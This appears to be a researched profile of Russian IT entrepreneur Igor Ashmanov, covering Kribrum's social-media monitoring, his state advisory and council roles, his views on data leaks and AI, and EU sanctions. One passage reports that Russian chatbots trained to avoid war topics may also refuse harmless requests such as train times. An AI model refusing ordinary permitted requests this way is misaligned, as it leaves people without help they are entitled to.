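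Kribrum also received a grant from the Ministry of Digital Development in 2022 to develop "Kribrum.OSINT", a system to identify "destructive" actions by social media users, according to the "war enablers" list of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. OpenSanctions reproduces the list's entry in its database record *Igor Stanislavovich ASHMANOV*. OSINT stands for open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from publicly available sources. EMIS also mentions the grant, but describes the product more neutrally as a system for analysing and visualising distributed data.

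"Destructive" has no fixed technical meaning, so someone has to translate it into categories a program can look for, and those choices largely determine whom the program flags. Such categories can be broad. The Radio Frequency Centre's list of 101 monitoring topics includes child pornography and material encouraging suicide, but also criticism of the president and of Russian healthcare.

### Meduza's 2019 investigation

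In 2019 Meduza's *The information nation* investigated the Scientific Research Computing Centre (GRCC), which belongs to the Russian president's property and administrative department. GRCC sold a service called Sherlock that could turn an e-mail address or a social media page into a dossier with a person's passport number, home address and criminal record. Meduza had screenshots and presentation slides, and nine people, two of them speaking under their own names, confirmed that Sherlock worked. The claim that Sherlock took data from illegally traded databases comes from experts and insiders, some of them anonymous. The department denied that GRCC worked with illegally obtained personal data.

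Meduza mentions Kribrum only briefly in the investigation. It notes that Kribrum's office is a 30-minute walk from GRCC's, but reports no business link between them. It describes Ashmanov as one of the few Russian IT entrepreneurs who defended the 2016 Yarovaya laws, which require telecommunications and internet companies to store users' communications in Russia. It also says that he "allegedly benefited personally" from these laws and had worked on earlier state censorship efforts, but gives no source for either claim. Ashmanov told Meduza he doubted that a state enterprise like GRCC could build something as complex as Sherlock, which he called "a second Yandex".

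There is stronger evidence that Ashmanov supported the Yarovaya laws than that he profited from them. Kribrum's documented business also differs from Sherlock's, since Kribrum collects public posts, while the laws cover private messages as well.

Ashmanov, Kasperskaya and Kribrum are not on *Russia's Digital Gulag*, the Anti-Corruption Foundation's 2026 list of 49 people and organisations that it holds responsible for state control of the Russian internet. Their absence doesn't mean that the foundation has cleared them, because most of the new list covers regulators, makers of blocking and wiretapping equipment, and state-controlled platforms, and the foundation had already named Ashmanov among its "war enablers".

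## Public roles, views on AI and sanctions, 2012 to 2026

The Anti-Corruption Foundation's case against Ashmanov is mostly political. The foundation's entries on him, which OpenSanctions reproduces, mention his two campaigns for Vladimir Putin, his seat on the Human Rights Council and his support for censoring and isolating the Russian internet, as well as Kribrum's grant.

### Party, advisory and campaign roles

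In June 2012 Ashmanov became co-chair of the Great Fatherland Party, a small nationalist party led by the writer Nikolai Starikov. It never won a seat in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Most of Ashmanov's later roles were in bodies that advise the state.

Ashmanov joined three groups working on the digital economy. At the Presidential Executive Office, he took part in the "Internet + society" and "Internet + sovereignty" subgroups under Igor Shchyogolev, a former communications minister. He also joined the Duma's Digital Economy Council, led by Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin, and the information security subgroup of a Ministry of Communications group. Volodin became speaker in 2016 and the ministry changed its name in 2018, so much of this work probably dates from around 2017.

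Governments consult people from the industry because those people know what a proposed rule would cost and whether it would work. But they also have their own interests. For example, a rule that state bodies must buy Russian software would help both Nanosemantics and Kasperskaya's InfoWatch.

Ashmanov has also lectured on big data, social networks and information warfare at the Military Academy of the General Staff and the academy of the Strategic Missile Forces. Information warfare includes spreading stories, true or false, to weaken an opponent's morale or affect its decisions, which makes Kribrum's attempts to tell planted stories from organic ones directly relevant.

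Ashmanov was one of Putin's campaign confidants in the presidential elections of March 2018 and March 2024. A confidant (*doverennoye litso*) formally registers to campaign for a candidate, for instance by speaking at meetings and in the media. A candidate can have hundreds of confidants, so the role doesn't show that Ashmanov is personally close to Putin. The French sanctions register lists him as part of Putin's "entourage proche", or inner circle, during the 2018 campaign, but this is most likely a mistranslation of "confidant".

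The Anti-Corruption Foundation objects that Putin's confidants helped to re-elect him in 2018 without real competition, and that those of 2024 volunteered to campaign for the man responsible for the war in Ukraine. This objection does not depend on how close Ashmanov and Putin are.

### The Human Rights Council

The council can write reports, comment on draft laws and raise problems when it meets the president, but it cannot change a law, overturn a court ruling or give orders to a state agency. The president can replace its members. In November 2022 Putin removed ten, including Igor Kalyapin, the founder of the Committee Against Torture, and appointed new members, including the war correspondent Alexander Kots.

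Ashmanov was a member of the council by February 2023 and was still on it in early 2024, according to Putin's election website. Sanctions records from November 2025 also list him as a member, but they repeat a description from 2023, so they are weak evidence that he was still on the council then.

In *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (European External Action Service, 2023), the EU's diplomatic service accused the council's chairman, Valery Fadeyev, of helping to subordinate the council to the government's line on the invasion of Ukraine. The council had a working group on the "special military operation", Russia's official name for the war, and Kots was a member. The Anti-Corruption Foundation says that Putin's government uses the council to simulate public debate. Members probably have more freedom to criticise on subjects unrelated to the war, such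 as data leaks.

In May 2024 Fadeyev complained that Russian chatbots avoided questions about the war. A developer can make a chatbot do this by putting a filter in front of the language model, so that any question that mentions certain names or subjects gets a stock reply. The developer can also train the model on examples in which the right answer is a refusal. Training works even on questions with unexpected wording, but the model may refuse harmless ones, such as a request for train times to a town near the front.

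Companies have a good reason to keep their chatbots from discussing the war. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces, and a language model can easily invent a casualty figure or repeat a Ukrainian account from its training text. The state's own censorship therefore probably caused the evasiveness that annoyed Fadeyev. He most likely wanted chatbots to give the Russian government's account of the war rather than discuss it freely. Stricter censorship would make developers even more cautious, unless the state also told them which answers were safe.

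### Personal data and technical fixes

Ashmanov has warned of "digital totalitarianism", a society in which whoever holds people's data can watch and control them in detail. He and Kasperskaya wrote the book *Digital Hygiene* (*Цифровая гигиена*), whose title presents looking after one's data as an everyday habit.

In July 2026 Ashmanov gave a two-part interview to the Russian news site Nakanune.RU. The first part deals with mass leaks of personal data, for which nobody takes responsibility. He argues there that the authorities are mistaken in trying to solve social problems by technical means.

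Fraud, which the interview also covers, is a good test of this argument. Suppose a man who has bought leaked data calls a pensioner and claims to be from her bank. She believes him because he knows her full name, her address and the last digits of her card. If the state blocks the app he used, he can call her on another one and tell the same story. Fining the company that lost her data, or teaching her to hang up and call the bank herself, might do more good.

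Technical measures can still help, because some fraudsters will give up if a block forces them onto a channel that costs more or reaches fewer people. Ashmanov's argument is more convincing as a warning against relying on such measures than as a case against using them.

The second part of the interview covers internet blocking and VPNs, among other subjects. Kasperskaya had already joined this dispute in the spring by criticizing Roskomnadzor.

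### Digital sovereignty and the AI race

Digital sovereignty has been a theme of Ashmanov's work since at least the "Internet + sovereignty" subgroup. The case for it is that relying on foreign technology is risky. A hospital, for example, may keep its records on one foreign company's servers and read them with another's software. If either company leaves the country or its government orders it to stop, the hospital can lose updates, support or even the records. Russian organisations faced this problem in 2022, when many Western technology firms suspended business in Russia.

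Domestic suppliers reduce that risk, but they may charge more for a worse product, particularly if the state has shut out their competitors. A government that controls the networks and the data can also use them against its own citizens. Supporters of digital sovereignty therefore have to explain what would limit the state once foreign companies have gone.

In the second part of his interview with Nakanune.RU, Ashmanov said that Russia would not catch up with the United States in AI and needed "asymmetric" measures instead. In military language, an asymmetric response avoids competing where the opponent is strongest, as when an army uses cheap drones against expensive tanks. The American advantage in AI lies largely in chips, data centres and money to train very large models. A country without these could concentrate on a few specialised uses, or adapt a model published abroad to its own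 needs.

These are only examples of a possible asymmetric policy, and the second conflicts with sovereignty. Adapting a foreign model saves most of the cost of training, but its original developers have already chosen its training texts and the answers it tends to give. Further training can change some of this, though it is hard to know how much remains. Training a model from scratch gives more control, but this is the expensive contest that Ashmanov thinks Russia cannot win.

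Ashmanov's pessimism about catching up is not unusual. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment research institute, Kiselev (2026) also thinks Russia is far behind. He connects the problem to the concentration of political power in a small circle. If he is right, choosing better AI projects won't help much. This would be another example of Ashmanov's point about technical answers to social problems, although Kiselev is much more critical of the Russian political system.

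### EU sanctions

The EU sanctioned Ashmanov on 25 February 2023, a year and a day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Five days earlier, the European External Action Service had sent member states a proposal to list 22 people and 8 entities. Nine of the 22, including Fadeyev and Ashmanov, were members of the Human Rights Council. Others worked for Iranian drone makers or Russian television. The final list, in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/429* (2023), had 87 people and 34 entities.

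The EU accuses Ashmanov of justifying the invasion of Ukraine, spreading Russian propaganda and disinformation about the war, and advocating stronger war censorship. It also mentions his council seat and his part in Putin's 2018 campaign. On these grounds it holds him responsible for supporting actions and policies that threaten Ukraine's territorial integrity, sovereignty and independence.

The published reasons do not quote or date anything Ashmanov said. The EU was more specific about some of his colleagues, accusing the lawyer Alexander Brod of denying Russian responsibility for war crimes in Bucha and Kots of calling for attacks on civilian infrastructure in Ukraine. The charge that Ashmanov spread propaganda and disinformation appears in almost the same words in the entries for several other council members, and only the censorship charge is particular to him. The EU normally keeps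 its supporting evidence in a separate file, so it may have had good grounds, but readers can't judge them from the published reasons.

The sanctions ban Ashmanov from travelling to the EU and freeze any assets he has there. Nobody in the EU may make money or other economic resources available to him. His entry on the sanctions list names Ashmanov and Partners and Kribrum as associated entities. This does not put the companies themselves on the list, but a European firm would have to check whether he owns or controls either company before paying it.

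Switzerland, Monaco and Ukraine list him too. He also appears in the French and Belgian registers, but only because they implement the EU's sanctions. OpenSanctions showed no American or British listing in November 2025.

Ashmanov is almost certainly still under EU sanctions. He was on the list in November 2025, according to *Igor Stanislavovitj ASJMANOV*, a record kept by the Latvian company Lursoft. On 22 September 2026 the EU extended its listings to 22 September 2029, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026).

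The EU removed only a few names from its sanctions list of more than 3,000 people and entities. The Brussels Times, in *EU sanctions tightened until 2029, targeting 3,000 linked to Russia's war* (2026), reports that the EU dropped three living people and one entity, as well as three people who had died. Two of the three living people were the billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026).

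### The charge of inconsistency

Ashmanov warns of digital control, yet he is president of a company that sells monitoring software, and both the EU and the Anti-Corruption Foundation describe him as a supporter of censorship.

Kribrum collects only what people have left open to the public, whereas a leak exposes things they never meant to publish, such as a passport number. One could defend Ashmanov on this ground, but Kribrum compiles psychological profiles, and someone who has posted over ten years about football, a sick parent and a protest has not chosen to publish one. Customers may also fail to keep such profiles safe. Hackers have already broken into the Radio Frequency Centre and the contractor Mikord.

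Another possible defence of Ashmanov's positions is digital sovereignty. A person who mainly fears foreign companies and governments can consistently want the Russian state to have more control over data and over what people read, because on this view the danger depends on who holds the power. This makes his positions more coherent, but it offers Russians little protection, since their own government, unlike a foreign company, can arrest them for a post.

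His support for the Yarovaya laws of 2016 is harder to reconcile with his complaint about leaks, because making companies store more private messages gives thieves and corrupt employees more to take. He may have changed his mind in the ten years since, but Kribrum received its grant for software to identify "destructive" behaviour only four years before he criticised the authorities for treating social problems with technical means.
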